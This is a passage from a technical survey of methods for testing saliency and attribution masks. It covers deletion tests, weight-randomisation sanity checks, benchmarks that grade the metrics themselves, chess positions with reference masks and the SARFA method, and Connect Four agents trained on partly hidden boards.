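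Deletion can fail to detect that a mask leaves out a cell the model needs. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if cells 1 and 2 are both on, like the lamp that needs both switches. Under mask B, deleting either of the top two cells sends the output to 0. Under mask C, deleting cell 1 does the same. The two curves are identical, and both masks get an AOPC of 0.8, the highest possible value for this model. The output is already 0 after the first deletion, so the score doesn't depend on whether the mask also includes cell 2.

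If either cell alone is enough, deleting cells in mask B's order removes both in the first two steps and scores 0.6. Mask C's order removes cell 1 first and the rest at random, which scores 0.4 on average. So in this small example (again not from the papers), deletion detects a missed redundant feature but not a missed essential one. The reverse procedure, which starts with an empty input and reveals the top-rated cells first, would detect the missed essential cell, because the output stays at 0 until both cells are visible.

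Deletion also produces off-distribution inputs. Remove-and-retrain, a variant, tries to avoid this. The experimenter deletes the top-rated pixels from every image in the training and test sets, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with the same kind of deletions, the altered test images should no longer be off-distribution for it.

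However, the masks explain the original model, not the new one. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only the first, a perfect mask marks only the first. Deleting that feature may not lower the new model's accuracy, because the new model can learn to use the second. Remove-and-retrain therefore mostly measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain. The shape of the holes may also differ from class to class, in which case the new model can use it to predict the label.

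### Randomising the model's weights

The second test checks whether a mask depends on the model it explains, as it should. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new masks with the original ones. If the masks hardly change, the method cannot be describing what the network learned.

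They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their masks should look different from those of a properly trained network.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's mask by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' masks barely changed as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that the masks resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. These methods had done well on other metrics, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

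For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the mask values. In the masks for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new masks stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the mask whatever the weights are.

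Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation check if the signs of its attributions are kept, in a reply cited by Binder, Weber and colleagues in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the choice of task as a confounding factor and presents custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, and that results depend on the randomisation technique.

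Binder and colleagues add two objections of their own. The first is that the test rewards noise. A common way to compare masks before and after randomisation is structural similarity (SSIM), which contains this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two masks within a small patch, the σ² terms are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have an expected covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A procedure that ignored the model and drew random numbers would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did well.

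Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water, the layers above them cannot either. A faithful mask should then leave the water blank both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two masks is correct. Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised everything from layer 12 upwards. Masks from layer-wise relevance propagation kept many of the same outlines and still showed the lake and grass as irrelevant. In ResNet-34, where shortcut connections carry signals past individual layers, even the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

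The noise argument is convincing, and it means the test can't rank methods. The second objection applies only while some trained layers remain, so it doesn't obviously account for a mask that looks the same after every layer has been randomized. A method that fails in that case probably ignores much of what the network learned. But passing only shows that a method's masks change, and they may still leave out an essential feature every time.

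Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than three gradient-based methods on an occlusion test that replaced regions with a blurred copy. This ranking conflicts with the one from randomisation, but occlusion tests are also open to doubt, so the result doesn't show which ranking is right.

### Grading the metrics themselves

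One way to check a metric is to give it a mask known to be correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2024) did this with decision trees, which make a prediction through a series of yes/no tests on single pixels. The pixels tested on the way to each prediction are known exactly, and the researchers weighted each one by its impurity value, a standard measure of how mixed the training examples are at a branch.

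They trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each dataset contained 52,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels. Black patches blend into a black background but look strange on a textured one, so the second dataset should produce more off-distribution inputs.

| Metric | Value expected for a perfect mask | Black background | Textured background |
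|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They say all four got much worse on textured backgrounds, although region perturbation in fact rose slightly.

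The collapse of faithfulness correlation and infidelity is strong evidence that these metrics respond to the background as well as to the quality of the mask. The shortfall on black backgrounds is harder to interpret. Region perturbation averages the fall in the output, so its highest possible value depends on how far the output can fall. Even the perfect mask in the four-cell example reached only 0.8. The impurity weights are also a choice. Impurity describes how a branch divides the training data, which need not match the effect of deleting that pixel from one particular image. The trees make it certain which pixels the model consulted, but not how much credit each one deserves. (These objections are not in the paper.)

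MetaQuantus, a procedure by Hedström and colleagues, tests a metric without needing a correct mask. It checks whether the metric stays stable under changes too small to alter the model's prediction and responds to changes large enough to alter it. For each kind of change, one measure compares the distribution of the metric's values before and after, and another checks rankings. The metric should rank the attribution methods in the same order after small changes, and it should give masks disrupted by large changes worse values than the originals. The final score is the average of the four results, and the ideal score is 1.

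On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, none of the ten metrics they tested came close to 1:

| Metric | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.697 |
| Relevance mass | 0.580 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 |

When they disrupted the model, the pointing game gave the resulting mask a lower score in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Part of this is built in, because a pass/fail score often produces a tie and the procedure counts ties as failures. The ideal value of 1 is also out of reach for most metrics. One of the four parts is an average p-value, and if small changes merely shift a metric up or down at random, that average will be about 0.5. (Both points are inferences from the formulas.)

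Pixel flipping scored highest of these metrics on MetaQuantus, but its close relative, region perturbation, was among those that failed to identify perfect masks in the decision-tree study. The two results are compatible because, as Hedström and colleagues warn, a metric can be reliable without being valid. Only a test with a known answer can show whether a metric is valid.

### Sixteen benchmarks and no agreed winner

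The 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues classifies sixteen image benchmarks by seven features. The counts below come from its overview table, but its charts give slightly different counts for the first and third rows.

| Feature | Options and number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Type of visual element | simple shapes 6, complex figures 5, real photographs 5 |
| Position of the elements | random 10, fixed 6 |
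| Background | uniform 6, composite 4, none 6 |
| How the ground truth is defined | location of a known element 12, importance set in advance 3, measured by removing parts 1 |
| Values in the ground truth | yes/no 12, exact values or signs 3, relative order 1 |
| Usable with other datasets | no 11, yes 5 |
| Type of score | spatial overlap 13, correlation 1, comparison of distributions 1, comparison of models or inputs 1 |

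These choices tend to go together. All twelve benchmarks with yes/no masks use scores based on spatial overlap, and the five that work with other datasets all arrange real photographs in a grid. At least six of the sixteen use relevance mass, under various names, so a mask can omit an essential feature without lowering its score. The review notes that one of them, Focus, also lets researchers compute recall on the same images.

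Researchers tested 32 explanation methods across the sixteen benchmarks, and their results differ on which method is best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to differences in models, datasets and design assumptions. They did not rerun the benchmarks with one factor changed at a time, so we can't tell from their review how much each factor contributes. The choice of score could by itself explain some of the disagreement, since two scores can rank the same pair of masks in opposite orders.

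The review finds that some methods never rank first in any benchmark, and suggests that these methods may be unreliable. That may be true of the ones that many benchmarks have included, but by the review's totals, 13 of the 32 methods appeared in only one benchmark and so had only one chance to rank first.

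## Chess positions with masks from the rules and from experts

Mücke and Pfahler computed reference masks for chess positions from the rules of the game. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, asked strong players to mark the pieces that make a move work.

### Thirty million positions and three mask rules

Mücke and Pfahler took their positions from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its users' games. They kept games from May 2021 that ended in checkmate, skipped the first ten moves of each because many games start the same way, and drew positions at random from the rest. Ordinary positions far outnumber checks, and checks far outnumber checkmates, so they accepted positions from the rarer classes more often. They ended up with 30 million positions, about 10 million in each class.

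A short program then computed three yes/no masks for every position:

- The "no check" mask marks every square the opponent controls.
- The "check" mask marks the start and end squares of every legal move. A single legal move proves that a check is not checkmate.
- The "checkmate" mask marks every piece whose removal would end the mate. These are the attackers, the pieces that protect them, the pieces that guard escape squares, and the king's own pieces that stand in its way.

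Users of the dataset can choose which mask to apply to which class. In their own experiment, Mücke and Pfahler paired each class with the mask of the same name.

The "check" mask explains why a position isn't checkmate, but not why it is check. In one of the paper's printed examples, a black pawn on g4 gives check to a white king on h3. A second pawn on f5 protects the first, and a black rook on e2 guards g2 and h2, so White's only legal move is king to h4. The mask therefore marks h3 and h4 and leaves out the pawn that gives the check. A mask of just that pawn and the king would explain the check well, but its correlation distance from the official mask would be 0.52, where 0 is perfect and 1 means unrelated. (The reading of the diagram and the arithmetic are not in the paper.) The tested methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.62 on this class, so those results may be a poor measure of how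 good the methods are.

### Eight settings on one network

The network receives each position as twelve 8-by-8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece. Each grid has a 1 wherever its kind of piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. The network has four convolutional layers and 782,851 trainable parameters, and it classified 99.02% of unseen positions correctly.

Mücke and Pfahler ran seven attribution methods on it, one of them at two layers, for a total of eight settings. Each method returns twelve scores per square, and they kept the largest absolute score. Occlusion and feature ablation have identical results throughout, presumably because both set one input value at a time to zero, so there are only seven distinct sets of results. The table gives the average correlation distances. Its second column is not in the paper.

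| Method | Can it mark an empty square? | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and feature ablation | no | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | no | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | no | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | yes | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | yes | 0.91 | not given | 0.40 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | yes | not given | not given | 0.41 |
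| Plain gradient | yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

### Did the network overlook the pawns?

In the checkmate with the black queen on h5, four methods gave low scores to the essential pawns on f4 and g2: Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Mücke and Pfahler point out that the queen's attack is easy to recognise because one only has to know how one piece moves. To see why the pawns matter, one has to know how kings and pawns move and look one move ahead.

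This would be a good explanation if the network had failed to learn about such pawns, but the paper's results for checkmate suggest that it did learn about them. There, occlusion's masks had an average correlation distance of only 0.05 from the essential pieces.

To see how close that is, suppose that the correct mask has four squares and that occlusion marks three of them equally but misses the fourth. The distance would be 0.14. If it missed two of the four, as a mask of only the king and queen would in this position, the distance would be 0.30, which happens to be the average for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion therefore can't have been missing a piece in most positions, and the network's output must usually depend on all of the essential pieces. (This is an inference from the averages. Mücke and Pfahler do not print an occlusion mask for the position with the queen on h5, and the network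 could be wrong about that one.)

This calculation counts the mated king as part of the correct mask. The paper's list of marked pieces doesn't include the king, although removing it would end the mate. If the masks left it out, an occlusion mask that marked the king as strongly as three essential pieces would be 0.14 away from the correct mask. The average of 0.05 suggests that the masks include the king, or that the network's output hardly changes when the king is removed.

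So the network seems to use the pawns, and the gradient-based methods understate their importance. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input value, but a pawn is either on the board or not, and removing it can affect the output very differently.

The checkmate benchmark doesn't show that occlusion is the best method in general, because the mask comes from a removal test that uses the rules of chess in place of the network. Occlusion applies the same test to the network, so if the network had learned the rules perfectly, occlusion would give large scores to exactly the pieces in the mask. Mücke and Pfahler suggest replacing the network with a program that applies the rules, so that model errors can't affect the result. That would be useful for testing other methods that need only a model's outputs, but occlusion would then agree with the mask almost by definition.

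The agreement does show that the network works well on positions with a piece removed. The result usually still looks like a chess position, so removing a piece is much less disruptive than blacking out a patch of a photograph.

### How a blank mask would have done

Integrated Gradients ranks first on checkmate by Euclidean distance and occlusion does badly, mainly because of the scale of their scores. Mücke and Pfahler rescaled the masks to between 0 and 1 for their pictures but apparently not for their distances. Some occlusion scores must be far above 1, which implies that the masks explain the network's raw class scores rather than its probabilities.

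A completely blank mask is a useful comparison, though the paper doesn't include it. Its Euclidean distance from the correct mask is the square root of the number of marked squares, so it would be 2 for a checkmate with four marked squares. Integrated Gradients averaged 2.78. A blank mask would do worse than that only if the correct mask had at least eight marked squares, and the printed examples that are easy to check have only three essential pieces plus the king.

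Mücke and Pfahler also report the Chebyshev distance, the largest difference from the true mask at any single square. A blank mask has a distance of exactly 1 whenever the true mask has at least one marked square. All 24 of the Chebyshev averages in their three tables are above 1, so a blank mask would have scored better than every method on every class.

Mostly blank masks may have produced the best Chebyshev distance on "no check", which was 1.004, for Guided Grad-CAM at the first layer. The table has no correlation for that setting. Correlation is undefined when a mask has the same value everywhere, so some of these masks were probably blank, and mostly blank masks would give a distance this close to 1. They would also give a Euclidean distance close to the reported 5.48 if the opponent controls about 30 squares in a typical position. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM was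 closest to the correct masks overall. At the last layer, its Euclidean distance on "no check" was 5.07, slightly better than a blank mask's, but its correlation distance of 0.91 means that its masks barely correlated with the controlled squares.

### Why some methods can never mark an empty square

An empty square has a 0 in all twelve grids. Input times gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, so every score on an empty square is zero whatever the gradient is:

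$$x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=0\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=0$$

Integrated Gradients multiplies its integral by the difference between the input and baseline values. The usual baseline is zero, and the input is also zero on an empty square, so the square's score is zero.

Occlusion replaces a 0 with a 0, which leaves the input and therefore the output unchanged. None of this depends on what the network has learned. (The derivation and the conclusions below are inferences and do not appear in the paper.)

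Empty squares matter in chess. The black queen on h5 checks the white king on h3 only because h4 is empty. A network that classifies the position correctly has to take h4 into account, but these methods always leave it unmarked.

This does not lower their scores for checkmate, because the correct mask marks only occupied squares. But it severely limits them for "no check", because most of the squares an opponent controls are usually empty. If the opponent controls 30 squares and only six are occupied, the best mask these methods could produce would mark only those six, and its correlation distance would still be 0.66.

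The table follows this pattern closely. On checkmate, every method that cannot mark an empty square did better than every method that can, and on "no check" the order was reversed. Mücke and Pfahler took the poor match on "no check" as a sign that the network uses other criteria. It may, but three of the distinct methods could not have matched the mask even if the network had used every controlled square.

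Methods that can mark empty squares have a different problem. The plain gradient has a value for each square in all twelve grids, and Mücke and Pfahler keep the largest. The score for g2 might therefore come from the effect of adding a black knight there rather than from the white pawn that stands there. This could explain why the plain gradient did worst on checkmate.

A designer could add a thirteenth grid with a 1 on every empty square, so that input times gradient and Integrated Gradients could give empty squares credit.

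### Two rooks on the back rank

The checkmate rule also has a weakness when two pieces can do the same job. In one back-rank mate, the black king is on h8, black pawns are on g7 and h7, a white rook is on a8, and the white king is far away. The rook attacks along the eighth rank, and the black king's own pawns prevent it from stepping off. Without the rook there is no check, and without either pawn the king escapes to that pawn's square. Leaving the king aside, the rule therefore marks the rook and both pawns.

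Adding a second white rook on b8 changes the correct mask. White could reach this position by capturing a black piece that had been blocking the first rook. If we remove either rook, the other gives mate, so neither is essential and the rule marks neither. The correct mask now contains only Black's two pawns and leaves out every piece that could be giving check.

Shapley values do give the rooks some credit. In the table, the output is 1 for mate and 0 otherwise, and both kings always stay on the board. The example and its arithmetic are not in the paper.

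| Piece | Removal score, one rook | Shapley value, one rook | Removal score, two rooks | Shapley value, two rooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn g7 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Pawn h7 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Rook a8 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Rook b8 | – | – | 0 | 1/12 |

A rook contributes only if both pawns are already there and the other rook isn't, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders of adding the pieces. Even so, a method that marked both pawns and one rook would show a complete reason for the mate, and the benchmark would penalise it for including the rook.

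The knight on g4 in the earlier position is a milder case. It guards h2, an escape square for the white king, but the mask leaves the knight out because the queen also guards h2. Mücke and Pfahler don't report how many of their 10 million checkmates contain such duplicates.

The problem extends beyond chess and beyond removal. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial data built from AND and OR rules. Every method they analysed missed necessary information in at least some cases.

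### SARFA: explaining a move instead of a position

Puri and colleagues wanted to explain why a chess program chooses a particular move. Such a program assigns an expected reward, Q(s, a), to each legal move a in a position s, and plays the move â with the highest value. The simplest approach is to remove a piece, which gives a new position s′, and measure how far the value of â falls from Q(s, â) to Q(s′, â). Iyer and colleagues did this in 2018. In the same year, Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the value of the whole position or in the program's preferences over all its moves.

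Puri and colleagues argue that these scores mark too many pieces. In their main example, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. The move depends on a white knight on a4, which protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so the earlier methods mark it as important.

Their method is called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece disappears:

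$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

Δp is the "specific" part. If removing a piece lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

For the "relevant" part, SARFA computes the same kind of shares among the other moves only, leaving out â. It compares these before and after the removal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and turns the result into a number K between 0 and 1:

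$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}$$

K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing and gets smaller as they shift. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose a program has three moves with Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and plays the first. The table shows what happens when each of three pieces is removed. The numbers are not from the paper.

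| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in Q(s, â) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| B | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 5, 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The method of Iyer and colleagues gives pieces A and B the same score because removing either one lowers the value of the chosen move by 2 points. SARFA gives them different scores because it also considers the other moves. Without A, the chosen move is no better than the others, so A is a reason to play it. Removing B makes every move worse but leaves the chosen move best by the same margin.

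Piece C gets the highest score of the three, although removing it leaves the chosen move exactly as good as before and makes another move much better. Puri and colleagues say that such a piece should not be marked, and give as an example a black pawn on c6 whose removal would improve a different bishop move. K falls when C is removed, but not by enough to offset the large Δp. With only two other moves, which start out equal, K cannot fall below 0.59, so the penalty is stronger when there are many alternatives.

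It is also debatable whether a piece like C should be unmarked. C doesn't help the chosen move work, but it prevents the alternative from working, so without C the program would play a different move. A mask can explain why a move is good or why the program preferred it to another move, and these two explanations can mark different pieces.

The scores also depend on the unit of the Q-values. If removing a piece changes them from (3, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), the piece scores 0.35. In hundredths of a pawn, which chess programs often use, the same values change from (300, 100, 100) to (200, 100, 100), and the piece scores almost zero because the first move has nearly the whole share both before and after the removal.

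Puri and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of SARFA. It removes pieces but never adds them, so it can't mark an empty square or an open file. It can't score the kings, because a position without a king is illegal. It also removes only one piece at a time, so it doesn't measure how pieces depend on each other, and two redundant defenders could both score zero.

### A hundred puzzles marked by experts

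To compare SARFA with the earlier methods, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200, about master strength, marked the pieces they considered important for that move. A piece counted as important if at least two of the three marked it.

Puri and colleagues tested the methods on Stockfish 10, which combines a hand-written evaluation of positions with a search through possible continuations. SARFA's ROC area was 0.92. They report that SARFA outperformed both earlier methods, and that combining its two parts with a harmonic mean worked better than using either part alone or combining them in other ways.

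The figure depends on whether the comparison includes empty squares, which is unclear from the paper. Suppose a board has 20 pieces, five of them important, and the 44 empty squares count as unimportant and always score zero. A method that scores an important piece above an unimportant one only 69% of the time would still reach 0.92 (this calculation is not in the paper).

Puri and colleagues also checked whether the result was stable. They removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked, recomputed the masks and again got 0.92. They got the same figure when they removed a piece that SARFA had scored low. This shows that the average quality didn't change, but individual masks may have.

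One of their printed examples resembles Mücke and Pfahler's example with the pawn on f4. White sacrifices a queen on h7, the black king has to capture it, and a rook then gives mate on h5. The mate depends on a white bishop that guards the escape square g6. SARFA marks the bishop as well as the rook and queen, whereas the gradient-based methods in Mücke and Pfahler's example missed the guarding pawn. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programs and the questions are different. Stockfish searches several moves ahead, so removing the bishop directly changes the result of its search.

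### Why expert marks measure plausibility

The experts marked the pieces that they thought made the move work, without examining how Stockfish arrived at it. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the page where Puri and colleagues present the data, describes a comparison with what experts "actually pay attention to". Agreement with these marks therefore measures a mask's plausibility to experts.

Expert opinion is more reliable for chess than for photographs. When a puzzle has only one correct move, the rules largely determine which pieces make it work, and a program that finds the move by searching must be sensitive to many of the same pieces. The experts' marks are therefore good evidence of which pieces matter in the position, but weaker evidence of which pieces affected the program's choice, because the program might have rejected an alternative move because of a piece the experts considered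 irrelevant, like piece C above.

A simple extension would be to remove each piece that the experts marked and check whether Stockfish still plays the same move. This would bring the test closer to measuring faithfulness. Puri and colleagues' stability test removed only pieces that the experts or SARFA rated unimportant.

They also tested whether the masks help people. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 each solved fifteen puzzles with no mask, a mask from SARFA, or a mask from an earlier method.

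| Mask shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. According to the text, masks from the method of Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than no mask, but in the table, players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a mask, and took longer. Swapping the last two rows would make the statement correct for time but not for the number of puzzles solved. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure matches any comparison in the table.

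SARFA's advantage over no mask is 16 percentage points in both accounts, which is fairly large. But this shows only that the masks were good hints. A mask that highlighted the pieces in the printed solution would probably have helped at least as much, without containing any information about Stockfish.

### Later work on chess and a related game

No later study seems to have used Mücke and Pfahler's positions to test masks. Work on removal methods continued with *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021) and a thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, which adapts LIME to chess. The thesis reports that its method performs about as well as existing methods on 102 puzzles. The method can also move a piece instead of removing it, so it can score the king.

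Breakthrough, a board game that a player wins by getting a piece to the far side, is a useful comparison. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) trained a Breakthrough network in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, and explained the network's estimate of who was winning. The dissertation builds on tests from *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*.

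In one test, Pálsson removed the piece that each method ranked highest and let the program play on against itself. In evenly balanced positions, the player to move won 51% of games before the removal. Removing the top-ranked piece lowered this to 31% for occlusion, 34% for LIME and 38% for Integrated Gradients. For the plain gradient it fell only to 49%, so that method had mostly failed to identify important pieces.

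Another test measured the score each method gave to the piece that went on to reach the far side, four half-moves before it did so. Pálsson considers this piece critical and expects a good method to score it highly. LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values did best. Occlusion gave the winning piece the least weight, even though it had found the most damaging piece to remove. This may be because a player who is about to win often has a second piece that could do it instead, as with the two rooks, though this is a guess and Pálsson doesn't test it. The winning piece is also only an approximate ground truth, because the network may have based its estimate on something else.

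*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) computes Shapley values for every piece except the kings. It first converts Stockfish's evaluation into a probability that White wins, with 0.5 as the value of a board with only the two kings. If removing pieces produces an illegal position, it switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, it counts it as a draw. Exact calculation is practical only up to about 14 pieces.

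The method's scores can be surprising and informative. In one position that is winning for Black, a white pawn on f4 gets a score in Black's favour, because White could give checkmate in several versions of the position that lack the pawn. But Spinnato warns that a piece's score is an average over many boards rather than the effect of removing it from this one. In the two-rook mate, for example, both rooks would probably score highly because a rook is enough to win on most nearly empty boards, which has little to do with the mate. Spinnato judges his examples by chess understanding and cites Mücke and Pfahler, but he doesn't use their masks.

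Czech (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, used Integrated Gradients to check whether newly added input features contributed to a neural chess network's decisions. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, present a masking method that they say is guaranteed to show all and only the information a chess model uses. Positions whose essential pieces are known would be a natural test of that claim.

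Most recent research examines the network's internal values instead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies Leela, a strong chess program whose network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can run the network on an altered position, copy the internal values for one square into the original run, and measure how the chosen move changes. This technique, called activation patching, also gives a map of the board, and it can show effects for empty squares because they have internal values too. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the squares that pieces will move to later have unusually large effects.

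That paper also tracks how the model's preferred move changes from layer to layer. In one position, a capture on e3 has a probability of 51% at the eighth layer but only 0.2% in the final output, where a check on h2 has 93%. A mask for the final output could at best show why the model chose the check, and it would not show that the model had favored the capture earlier.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) briefly reviews research on chess networks. The studies it describes look for chess concepts in a network's internal values or switch off individual components, and none compares input masks with known answers.

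## Connect Four agents trained to play with hidden information

Removal tests on images are hard to trust because blacking out, blurring or randomising part of a photograph produces an input unlike those the model was trained on. In 2022, Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this problem by training Connect Four agents on boards with some information hidden, so the boards used to test a mask were similar to many the agents had already seen.

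### How a mask can create a feature

The masks that formed a bird's head come from Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta's *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021). Their method gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, replaces the low-weight pixels with random noise n, and looks for the weights s that change the network's score Φ as little as possible:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(s\odot x+(1-s)\odot n)\big)^2\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i s_i\le k$$

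The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and k limits how much of the image the mask can keep. Frank-Wolfe is the optimisation algorithm.

Macdonald and colleagues evaluated the masks with a version of pixel flipping that keeps the top-ranked pixels, randomises the rest and measures the squared change in the score. The method optimises this same quantity, which explains how masks with an invented bird's head could do so well on the test.

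Filling the gaps realistically would prevent this. Wäldchen and colleagues say a realistic fill would probably surround a patch of black pixels with more black, so the outline would disappear. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, and Macdonald and colleagues chose plain noise because fills that adapt to the data can make it harder to uncover the classifier's reasoning. For example (not one from the paper), a fill-in program given a beak might paint the rest of the bird, and the mask would then partly describe the fill-in program.

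A developer can also tamper with masks by swapping in a model that gives the same answers on real data but behaves differently on off-distribution inputs. This changes the masks and can hide a bias. Wäldchen and colleagues cite demonstrations of this for gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Grad-CAM and Shapley-based methods. If the model was trained on partial inputs, changing its responses to them could also change its measured performance, so tests could reveal the tampering.

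### Hiding the colour but not the piece

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the program changes its 1 to a 0 in the colour grid. The empty-squares grid still shows that the square is occupied, so the network can determine which columns are full and therefore which moves are legal.

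The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of the seven columns, and a value, which estimates the final reward. It learns by playing against itself, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and −2 for an illegal move, which ends the game.

On every turn in training, the program draws a random percentage and hides the colours of that share of the pieces, again chosen at random. Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents:

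- FI always sees full information.
- PI-50 plays with between 0 and 50% of the colours hidden.
- PI-100 plays with between 0 and 100% hidden.

One hidden colour costs a perfect reasoner nothing, because the players take turns. If there are 20 pieces on the board and 10 red and 9 blue ones are visible, the last one must be blue. Similarly, a mask that reveals every red piece and no blue one gives away the whole board to a player that can count. There is no evidence that PI-50 counts pieces, and random hiding rarely produces such a one-sided board. But the share of colours revealed is not quite the same as the share of information revealed. (This point is an inference from the rules.)

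### How well the agents play

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the agents against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses moves by simulating many games. They also took one game between two perfect solvers and counted how many of its 41 moves each agent would have chosen. The "original" agent comes from Crespo's 2019 master's thesis, whose design they extended.

| Test | Original | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
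|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against MCTS, 500 simulations | 92.0% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| Wins against MCTS, 1,000 simulations | 89.6% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 46.9% |
| Wins against MCTS, 2,000 simulations | 82.5% | 91.0% | 49.7% | 32.8% |
| Moves of the perfect game matched, out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

PI-50 is clearly weaker than FI against tree search. The two tied on the perfect game, but one game is too little to show which is stronger. Wäldchen and colleagues chose PI-50 to compare masks, and mention that they couldn't beat it. The masks therefore explain an agent that lost some strength by being trained to handle hidden colours.

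They also checked that the agents benefit from information, since a test that rewards useful information makes sense only if they do. FI and PI-50 got worse almost steadily as more colours were hidden at random. FI fell towards the level of random play because it had never trained on such boards, while PI-50 still played better than random even with no colours visible. PI-100's results were less regular, and it lasted slightly longer against a perfect solver when it saw less.

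### Scoring sets of revealed pieces

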